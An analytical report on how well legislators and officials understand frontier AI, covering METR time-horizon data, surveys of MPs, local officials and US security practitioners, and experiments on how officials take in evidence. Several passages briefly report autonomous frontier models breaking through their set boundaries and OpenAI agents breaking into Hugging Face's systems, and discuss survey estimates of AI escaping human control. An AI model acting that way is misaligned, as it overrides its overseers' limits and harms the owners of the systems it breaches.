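# How well legislators and officials understand frontier AI: the evidence from 2022 to 2026

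## What counts as understanding frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, led the field that spring, but newer models have long since surpassed it. Wide public attention began in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, legislators have held hearings and drafted bills on such models, several governments have founded institutes to test them, and China's party leadership has discussed AI in its study sessions.

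A government that misjudges what AI models can do may rely on them too heavily in one field and dismiss them in another. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 security practitioners, most of them with US government experience. Its foreword gives decision-makers' beliefs about AI the same importance as the models' actual abilities. "Understanding" covers several kinds of knowledge, and an official can have one without the others.

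### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but there is little agreement beyond that. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) collects several competing definitions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described a system that surpasses a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI proposed one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. In one interview, the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, went through half a dozen definitions and settled on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio objects that a calculator would qualify, which is a little unfair, but a sentence such as "AGI will arrive by 2030" is neither true nor false until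 the speaker defines the term. Since Buchanan had advised the White House on this subject, loose talk about AGI is poor evidence of ignorance.

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. Once the best models solve nearly every task, their scores no longer show which is stronger. Most benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark automatically, which leaves out much ordinary work.

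A raw benchmark score means little to a non-specialist, and the time horizon is an attempt to fix that. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### Capability from 2022 to 2026

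METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the organisation updates as it measures new models, sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then connects a model to tools and a program that lets it act in steps, and runs this "agent" six times on each task. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form:

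P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert takes to complete the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

The first four of the table's six dated points come from the January 2026 release of the current version of the measure, in which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on 228 tasks. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Anthropic gave the last value in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The series starts with GPT-4 because METR did not remeasure GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, on the current tasks.

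| Date | Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
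| March 2026 (date of test) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

These horizons are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long a model can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

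METR's warnings about the latest values are stronger. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has too few tasks hard enough for the newest models to fail. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the others. Changing the suite alone raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. In March 2026 METR also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the January figures in the table are somewhat too high.

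Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. On that reading, part of the steep rise in time horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet required less improvement in ability than the later gains did.

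The evidence for the end of 2026 is more mixed. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

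Company data from real work also show rapid improvement, from a lower base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own staff's work. A success rate below half on tasks of that length seems inconsistent with METR's horizon of 16 hours. The most likely reason is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking, while a researcher's tasks often do not.

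### Five things an official might grasp

The easiest thing to understand about frontier AI is that it matters. An official can learn this from a newspaper and sincerely believe it while knowing nothing about any particular model. A speech that calls AI the most important invention of the century is evidence only that the speaker understands its importance.

Knowing what current systems can do takes more work, because their abilities are uneven. Within OpenAI's own research, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top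 of its index. An official who expects a model to do everything its benchmark scores suggest misunderstands it about as badly as one who thinks it is a toy.

Understanding frontier AI also includes knowing how fast it is improving, because an accurate picture goes out of date. A briefing that described GPT-5 correctly in August 2025 understated the best measured horizon by a factor of about three the following February. The original METR paper gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019; the January 2026 revision gave 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Specialists also misjudge the pace. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By 5 March, with Claude Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she judged her software forecasts much too conservative. A minister can hardly be expected to know the current figure when a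 professional forecaster needed to revise hers within seven weeks, and a written official assessment starts going out of date as soon as the evidence for it has been collected. But officials can reasonably be expected to know that last year's briefing probably understates what AI can do now.

Understanding frontier AI also includes knowing how developers build these systems and how the systems fail. Developers train a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on huge amounts of text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network towards outputs that earn a reward. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. A person who knows this would have expected the uneven performance that METR and OpenAI measured. Knowing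 something about training also helps in reading legislation, since several laws define which models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training.

As examples of failure, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which frontier models acting with some autonomy broke through the boundaries set for them and took actions against real systems. They also ask what instructions the models had received, because a badly worded test can produce behaviour that looks like defiance. An official who has heard of the incidents but never thought to ask about the instructions has only part of the relevant knowledge.

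The remaining part is what a government can verify for itself, which officials probably discuss least. The practitioners in that survey agreed that the US government lacks dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Outside evaluators are only somewhat better placed. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the public this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is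 increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR has such access only at the companies' discretion.

An official who quotes "twice as fast" as an established fact knows the headline claim but has missed how little of it outsiders can check. One who answers "We do not know, and we have no means of finding out" can be better informed.

### When a statement is an error

An official's statement is an error only if it contradicts evidence that was public when the statement was made. In the autumn of 2025, METR's published time horizon for GPT-5 was a little over two and a quarter hours. An official who repeated that figure then was right, even though METR revised it upward in January 2026. Anyone who said in late 2025 that no AI model could complete a programming task that takes a person an hour was wrong, even if the policy the claim supported was sound.

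In one example from the press, Newsroom America wrote that METR's original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months. The 2025 paper gave about seven months. Four months is close to some later estimates, so the error does little harm, but anyone could have looked up the original figure.

An official's forecast should not be marked wrong for taking one side where experts disagreed, as they did about AGI. Salvaggio cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, published by early 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. (His title presents this as a finding about timing, but the question was about one method, not a date.) In the 2026 survey of security practitioners, by contrast, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032.

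The disagreement had not narrowed by November 2026. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning a rapid loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the same month Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. The two positions are partly compatible, since METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. It is still disputed whether success on clean tasks predicts success on messy ones a year or two later, and no public evidence settles the question.

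The rule is deliberately lenient, and it has two drawbacks. It doesn't count vague statements as errors. Nobody can refute the claim that AI will change everything, so a cautious speaker who knows nothing may be charged with fewer errors than a well-informed one who gives numbers. Deciding whether experts are divided also takes judgment, because almost any proposition has at least one dissenter. A low error count is therefore weak evidence that a speaker understands AI, though a specific error on a matter of public record does count against them.

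### Knowledge and position

An official's position on a bill does not show how well he or she understands frontier AI, because people who know very different amounts can take the same position. For example, a senator who voted against requiring outside testing of frontier models before release might never have heard of the incidents of summer 2026. Or the senator might have read every report on them and believe that the government has no competent testers and that the bill would produce paperwork. The senator might also have voted no because a company was building a data centre in his or her state, or because the party leadership asked for it.

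A speech is only slightly better evidence of what a legislator understands. The same senator might tell a union meeting that AI threatens thousands of jobs and tell investors a week later that the state will lead the AI economy. Both statements could be sincere, but each suits its audience, and a staff member may have written them.

Commentators often confuse what officials know with the positions they take. Salvaggio asks why policymakers act as though AGI were near when most researchers doubt it, and suggests that they believe the industry's hype. Some surely do, but an official who doubts that AGI is coming may still welcome the investment that its promoters bring, and will then behave much as a believer would. Better evidence of what officials know comes from statements that their interests less easily explain, such as a correct and specific answer to an unscripted question or an admission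 of fact that hurts their own side.

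## Surveys of what officials say they know and expect

Politicians have less reason to perform in a confidential survey than in a speech, because nobody can quote their answers back at the next election. All respondents also face the same questions. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers and polling firms surveyed British MPs, American state legislators, American local officials and US national security staff about AI. Most of the answers concern what respondents wanted or expected, and the published figures on knowledge are self-assessments.

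### Before ChatGPT

*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) draws on an October 2020 survey in which the polling organisation CivicPulse asked 690 American local officials which uses of AI they would accept. Officials from both parties supported using it for natural disaster planning. Local officials in 2020 had little reason to think about general-purpose models.

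Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report on state legislators in the same period. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 of them, following up an earlier email experiment, and by early 2022 129 offices in 44 states had responded, a rate of just under 2%. The respondents resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, chamber and length of service, though 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all legislators. However, people probably opened the email because they were interested in AI, and demographic comparisons can't check for that bias. The study also counts offices, so aides may have filled in some of the questionnaires.

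Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When they had to choose between two statements, 73% chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one that called its benefits for innovation tremendous and its risks manageable. The 96% support for careful management of AI is less informative, because hardly anyone would oppose it.

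These answers are all positions, and a legislator could want immediate regulation without being able to name a single AI system. The state laws of those years dealt with narrow software, such as programs that score the risk of releasing defendants before trial (Idaho, 2019) and AI that reviews videos of job interviews (Illinois, 2019). Two other results in the survey are more relevant to understanding. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI, but both parties on average ranked academics second among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social implications.

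### After ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local policymakers in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, within six months after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. If the two waves were independent random samples, the margin of error on that 18-point rise would be about six points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the chatbot itself from that of the press coverage and public warnings that followed.

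The officials' position had moved a long way in a few months, but the survey is less helpful on whether they understood AI any better by then. A little over half felt that they were not adequately informed (52% in the paper's summary, 54% in its main text), but both figures pool the two years, so they do not show whether officials' knowledge had improved. Hatz and colleagues found that the officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, along with gains in innovation and infrastructure. Much of that list would have fitted the debate about social media a few years earlier.

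British MPs were polled at about the same time. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov poll of 108 members of the House of Commons, commissioned by Appraise, an AI policy network, and conducted online between 3 and 31 May 2023. Of these MPs, 44% felt optimistic about AI, and 23% felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society. This is a good sample for a legislature of 650. If it can be treated as random, between 16% and 30% of all MPs felt they understood these implications. Even if every MP who felt informed was also optimistic, at least 21% of the sample were optimistic about AI without saying they understood its implications.

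UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* reports that only 6% of the same MPs thought existing regulators had the skills or expertise to handle AI, with 7% of Conservatives and 6% of Labour members saying so. This was awkward for the Conservative government, which had just decided to leave AI to those regulators. But 6% of a sample of 108 is only six or seven people, and most of the MPs surveyed had claimed little expertise in AI themselves. The low figure may reflect MPs' actual contact with struggling regulators, or only a general feeling that nobody was ready.

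Both polls are also old. The MPs answered two months after the release of GPT-4, and a general election in July 2024 replaced a large part of the House.

### What a self-rating measures

In April 2023, Fox News asked members of Congress to rate their knowledge of AI from one to ten (*AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*). Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself 1.5. Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Bacon each said 5, Mark Takano said 5 or 6, and Nancy Mace said 8 or 9. These five answers are anecdotal, so an average of them would not be meaningful.

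But two of the answers show a problem with the scale, because Lieu and Bacon both answered 5 despite their different backgrounds. Lieu had studied computer science and had introduced legislation written by ChatGPT that January, and he added that there was a lot he didn't know. Bacon had read a couple of books on AI.

A self-rating depends on both how much people know and how much they think there is to know. Learning about a subject often raises both, so a good briefing could leave a legislator's rating unchanged or even lower it. For the same reason, Mace's 8 or 9 cannot be compared with Lieu's 5. She may have known more than he did, or she may have thought there was less to know.

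The wording of the question matters as much. YouGov asked about AI's implications for citizens and society, which no researcher could claim to understand fully in May 2023. An MP who knew exactly how developers train a language model might honestly have said no, while a colleague who knew far less might have said yes. The question also leaves out most of what would be useful for an official to know about the models themselves.

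Self-rated understanding is still useful evidence. Admitting ignorance usually hurts a politician slightly, so low ratings are somewhat more believable than high ones. In the spring of 2023, however, admitting ignorance about AI did little harm and was also the expected answer, since every member of Congress who spoke to Fox News said that Congress needed to learn more about AI.

None of the figures in these surveys comes from a test with right and wrong answers, so they can show that many officials felt uninformed in 2022 and 2023, but not how much they knew. Such a test would not be hard to write, though persuading MPs to take it would be harder. It could ask how long a programming task the best current agents can usually complete, accepting answers within a factor of three, and whether a developer can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) after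 people have copied it.

### American security practitioners in 2026

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is much more recent and detailed. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, collected answers from 111 people to more than 70 questions, many about dates and probabilities.

IST recruited respondents through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. A little under a third of the 350 people invited took part, 16 of them in an interview instead of online. IST offered each person $150. About 87% had served in the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service, and the group included retired generals and former under secretaries. Only 17% of those with government experience, about 16 people, had been in Congress as a member, an aide or an employee of a support agency, and the published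 figures do not separate the members from the rest. The survey is good evidence about part of the executive branch but provides almost none about legislators.

The survey also describes people in that part of government who were already paying attention to AI. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is important. They also note that all the respondents were based in the United States, that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, and that people in interviews may have given the answers that sounded most responsible.

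The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the work. It hosts the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and nothing suggests that anyone altered an answer. But the funder's declared position is a reason to look closely at the choice of questions and the sponsors' summary of the answers.

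The survey's timing also affects its results. Tkeshelashvili pointed out at the launch that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). It closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so respondents who said that AI might escape human control were not reacting to that incident.

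IST asked respondents to name the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, so they were judging their colleagues, whereas YouGov asked MPs to grade themselves. The most common complaint was that the community underestimates how fast AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. Others said that senior officials lack technical expertise and so depend on what vendors tell them. Some thought that their colleagues expected too much of current models and underrated the difficulty of fitting them into military equipment.

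These respondents sit in the meetings, so their account deserves more weight than an outsider's. But it has an obvious bias, because most of them worked on AI for a living, and specialists in almost any subject think their superiors neglect it.

Respondents' views of AI in cybersecurity look up to date. In the survey's optional cybersecurity section, 92% said that current agents could discover software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% said that agents could match human experts at specific cyber tasks, according to the institute's web summary of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The break-ins by AI agents that came to light in the following weeks fit those answers well. These answers are the survey's closest evidence of knowledge, because the questions concern existing systems and later events offer some check on the answers.

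### Their timelines and the forecasters'

IST defined an "AGI-like" system as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Of the respondents, 63% expected such systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The median best guess was 2032, with superintelligence following about five years later, though 20 people thought superintelligence would never arrive.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that these timelines are close to the professional forecasting community's predictions. They cite the forecasting model of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and a question about the first "weakly general" AI system on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. They do not mention the panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. This is odd, because two of the survey's four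 authors work at FRI.

FRI surveyed its experts in April and May 2026, at almost the same time as IST's survey. FRI published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The other dates come from Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026.

| Forecasters | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A "weakly general" AI system | August 2028 |
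| IST's practitioners | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| FRI's superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| FRI's experts | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The claim holds for one of the two Metaculus questions, but IST's footnote cites the other. On that question, Metaculus forecasters expect the event about four years before the practitioners expect AGI. FRI's experts expect their version 18 years after the practitioners' date.

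The real gap is wider because FRI's 2050 date assumes that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. Half of that 80% falls before 2050, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. This figure is rough, since medians of different answers do not multiply exactly. IST's median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040.

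Some of the difference comes from the definitions. A reader may take "human-level" to mean the level of an ordinary person, while FRI's definition requires a system that beats nine professionals in ten in every mainly non-physical occupation. One person could consistently answer 2032 to the first question and 2045 to the second. Wording probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because IST's sample also favours people who take AI seriously enough to work on it. The practitioners may still be right, since specialists who expected slow progress have had to revise their forecasts before, as Cotra did in early 2026. But forecasters disagreed with one another, so there was no consensus for the practitioners' answers to match.

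Roughly one in six respondents had trouble with the format IST used for its headline AGI forecasts, which is a small reason for caution about the forecasts' precision. IST asked each person for the dates by which AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The dates have to run in that order because a cumulative chance cannot fall over time. Two respondents gave them in reverse, apparently because they misread the labels. Another 17 gave dates that were inconsistent in either direction, and IST kept only their 50% forecasts. Haste may explain most of these cases.

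### Control and catastrophe

IST also asked respondents how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards the two ends, so few were near the median.

IST wrongly states in its web summary of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. The figure is the median respondent's estimate of the probability that this would happen. Mauro records that Tkeshelashvili described respondents at the launch as "very confident" it would happen, but a median of 33% means that at least half of them thought it less likely than not.

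Most respondents thought catastrophe, which the survey defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050, was far less likely than humans losing control of AI. Only 26% gave catastrophe a probability of 10% or higher, and 40% gave it at least 5%. They rated it lower even though it could result from deliberate misuse as well as from runaway systems, and the question covered a longer period. Many of them must have imagined loss of control as something milder. In the written answers, several described people slowly handing over decisions until nobody remembers how to make them.

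The survey's most widely repeated figure is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculated it from two questions, one on how likely a catastrophe was and one on how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both. About 25 of them (45%) chose a higher range for the actual risk than for the acceptable risk, 9 (16%) chose the same range, and 22 (39%) chose a lower one. The 61% combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. The foreword nonetheless attributes the view to a majority of respondents. A heading in the appendix makes the stronger claim that most experts place the risk above their own threshold, although only 45% of the 56 did.

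The comparison also combines a belief about how dangerous AI is with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Of those who answered the question on acceptable risk, 35% would accept less than 1%, and another 24% declined to name a limit because they were too uncertain. Someone who puts the danger at 2% and would tolerate 0.5% counts towards the 61%, as does someone who puts it at 40% and would tolerate 20%, although the first person is strict about risk and hardly alarmed about AI. The 61% is evidence of discomfort among the people willing to put numbers on both questions, but it is poor evidence that officials think AI very dangerous and no evidence of what they know.

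### Biological weapons: a belief against the evidence

Most of the forecasts for 2032 in IST's survey cannot be checked yet, but one question asked whether AI was already increasing the risk of biological weapons development. The 25 people who took the section on chemical and biological weapons were mostly specialists in the field. Of these, 33% (about eight people) said that AI already increased the risk meaningfully, 37% (about nine) said that it would within two to three years, and 12% thought that it was unlikely ever to do so.

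These figures had already been misreported by the launch. In Mauro, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that 70% answered "already" and another 33% "within two to three years". Those shares add up to 103% because the 70% includes both groups. Hopkins was surprised to find more agreement than she finds among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The correct figures are less surprising, since only a third of a very small group thought that the danger had arrived.

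*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026), provided the best experimental evidence at the time. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate was that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, meaning lower success with AI, to 2.62 times.

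Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a real effect of some size. It does rule out that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virologists. This is relevant to the survey because the respondents' main shared fear was that AI lowers the barrier for less skilled attackers. Many of them also wrote that designing a pathogen is the easy part, and that the difficulty of growing, storing and spreading it stops people.

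The models had changed by the time IST asked its question. On 9 June 2026, while the survey was open, Anthropic published a report on its pre-release tests. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and governments have little means of checking it. It concerns capable organisations, whereas Hong's trial tested beginners. The version that customers use has safeguards and should pose less risk.

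A respondent who answered "already" in June 2026 could therefore point to a developer's warning about well-funded attackers. The randomised evidence on beginners, the group that worried respondents most, showed no clear effect and came from models a year older. Both this answer and that of the specialist who expected the danger in two or three years are defensible but unproven.

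## Experiments on how officials take in evidence

A survey shows what officials think at one moment, but not why. American local officials became much more supportive of regulating AI between 2022 and 2023, for example, but Hatz and colleagues could not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the press coverage around it. In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of a piece of information by giving it to a randomly chosen group of officials and withholding it from the rest. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in party, experience and interest in the subject, so any later difference too large to be due to chance comes from the information.

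How much these experiments reveal about officials' understanding depends on what the researchers measure. They can count clicks on a link, ask officials for an estimate before and after they see a study, or check two years later whether a government changed its policy. In their experiment on AI, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff counted clicks. The experiments with more demanding measures concern subjects such as preschools and taxes, so their results may not fully apply to AI.

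### Stories and fact sheets for state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories about AI attract legislators' attention as effectively as expert information does. In late 2021, the two Purdue University political scientists worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, about 7,300. The emails included an invitation to a webinar on AI, which the Schiffs hosted that December, almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

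Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. The versions combined three types of content with two emphases, either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. Some emails told a story, for example about the growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral, factual information with fact sheets. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. If the groups were equal, each version went to about 1,200 offices.

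The Schiffs counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. (In an article based on the paper, they put the figure for stories at 30%.) The ethical emphasis did as well as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

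These are relative increases, so if three in 100 control offices had engaged, a 34% rise would mean about four in 100. Some of the rise may come from the links themselves, since readers have more reason to click on a story about a wrongful arrest than on a think tank's home page. The lack of a clear difference between stories and expertise doesn't prove that the two work equally well, but it counts against the common assumption, behind many government task forces and fellowships, that legislators facing a technical subject mainly want technical information.

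Schiff and Schiff measured engagement but did not test what anyone had learned, so their claim that stories appear to help legislators "get up to speed quickly" goes further than their data. A click takes a second, and an aide may have made it. Jacobson and colleagues later surveyed 129 offices, but mostly asked for opinions. A legislator who read about Williams would know that facial recognition can pick out the wrong man, but might still have no idea how often that happens, which matters more for writing a rule on police use.

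Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The Schiffs could not assign either condition at random, so other differences between states may explain the pattern. The first result is still discouraging, since some state legislatures meet for only a month a year and those with the least access to information responded least when offered it.

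State legislators probably received few emails about AI in 2021. Such emails are no longer rare after four years of public argument about chatbots, so the size of the effect may well be different now.

### Mayors who paid for research

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured officials' beliefs and policies. Their first experiment involved 764 officials, nearly half of them mayors, at conferences for Brazilian municipalities in 2017 and 2018. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered the result of a real trial of such a programme, revealing only the trial's location and size beforehand. Officials could bid for the result with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they bid the equivalent of about $36. Most received the result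 regardless of their bid, so the researchers could also see how less interested officials reacted.

Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. They moved further for larger trials (sizes ranged from 123 to 4,667 participants), but rough calculations suggest that they still gave too little weight to size. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that officials resisted findings that contradicted their first guess, but measured beliefs only minutes after the officials read the result.

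The second experiment, which lasted much longer, covered the mayors of 1,818 municipalities who attended a convention in Brasília in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes. About 38% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their municipality sent such letters. In the control group, 32% did, and attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors stayed away, use of the letters must have risen by only about four points across the whole invited group.

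A session of less than an hour with a politician can evidently change what a government does, but it is less certain that the research evidence caused the change. The session may have reminded mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem, although it did not increase their use of another tax policy, financial incentives for paying. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without research behind it might have had similar effects. It was also easy to persuade mayors to adopt the policy, because the letters cost little and bring in money.

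### How much weight officials give to a study

An official can change his or her mind by the wrong amount. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people's reactions with a mathematical standard, Bayesian updating, which gives the correct new belief for someone with a given old belief and a given piece of evidence. In its simplest form:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

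k = V(old) / (V(old) + V(study))

V is the variance of the old belief or of the study's result, and a higher variance means more uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 4 points. If the study's standard error is also 1, k is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the standard error is 3, k falls to one tenth and the estimate should rise only to 2.2.

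Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about 84 (21%) were policymakers, generally mid-level government staff. The others worked for aid agencies or did research. In the main test, each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical school programme. The researchers then showed them results that were better or worse than they had expected, with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals, and asked for their probabilities again.

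Vivalt and Coville found that participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. In this setting, the two biases together could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. Participants' own 95% intervals were 31% too narrow. Policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, although they said they knew less about such programmes. The biases themselves did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the sample included so few policymakers that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

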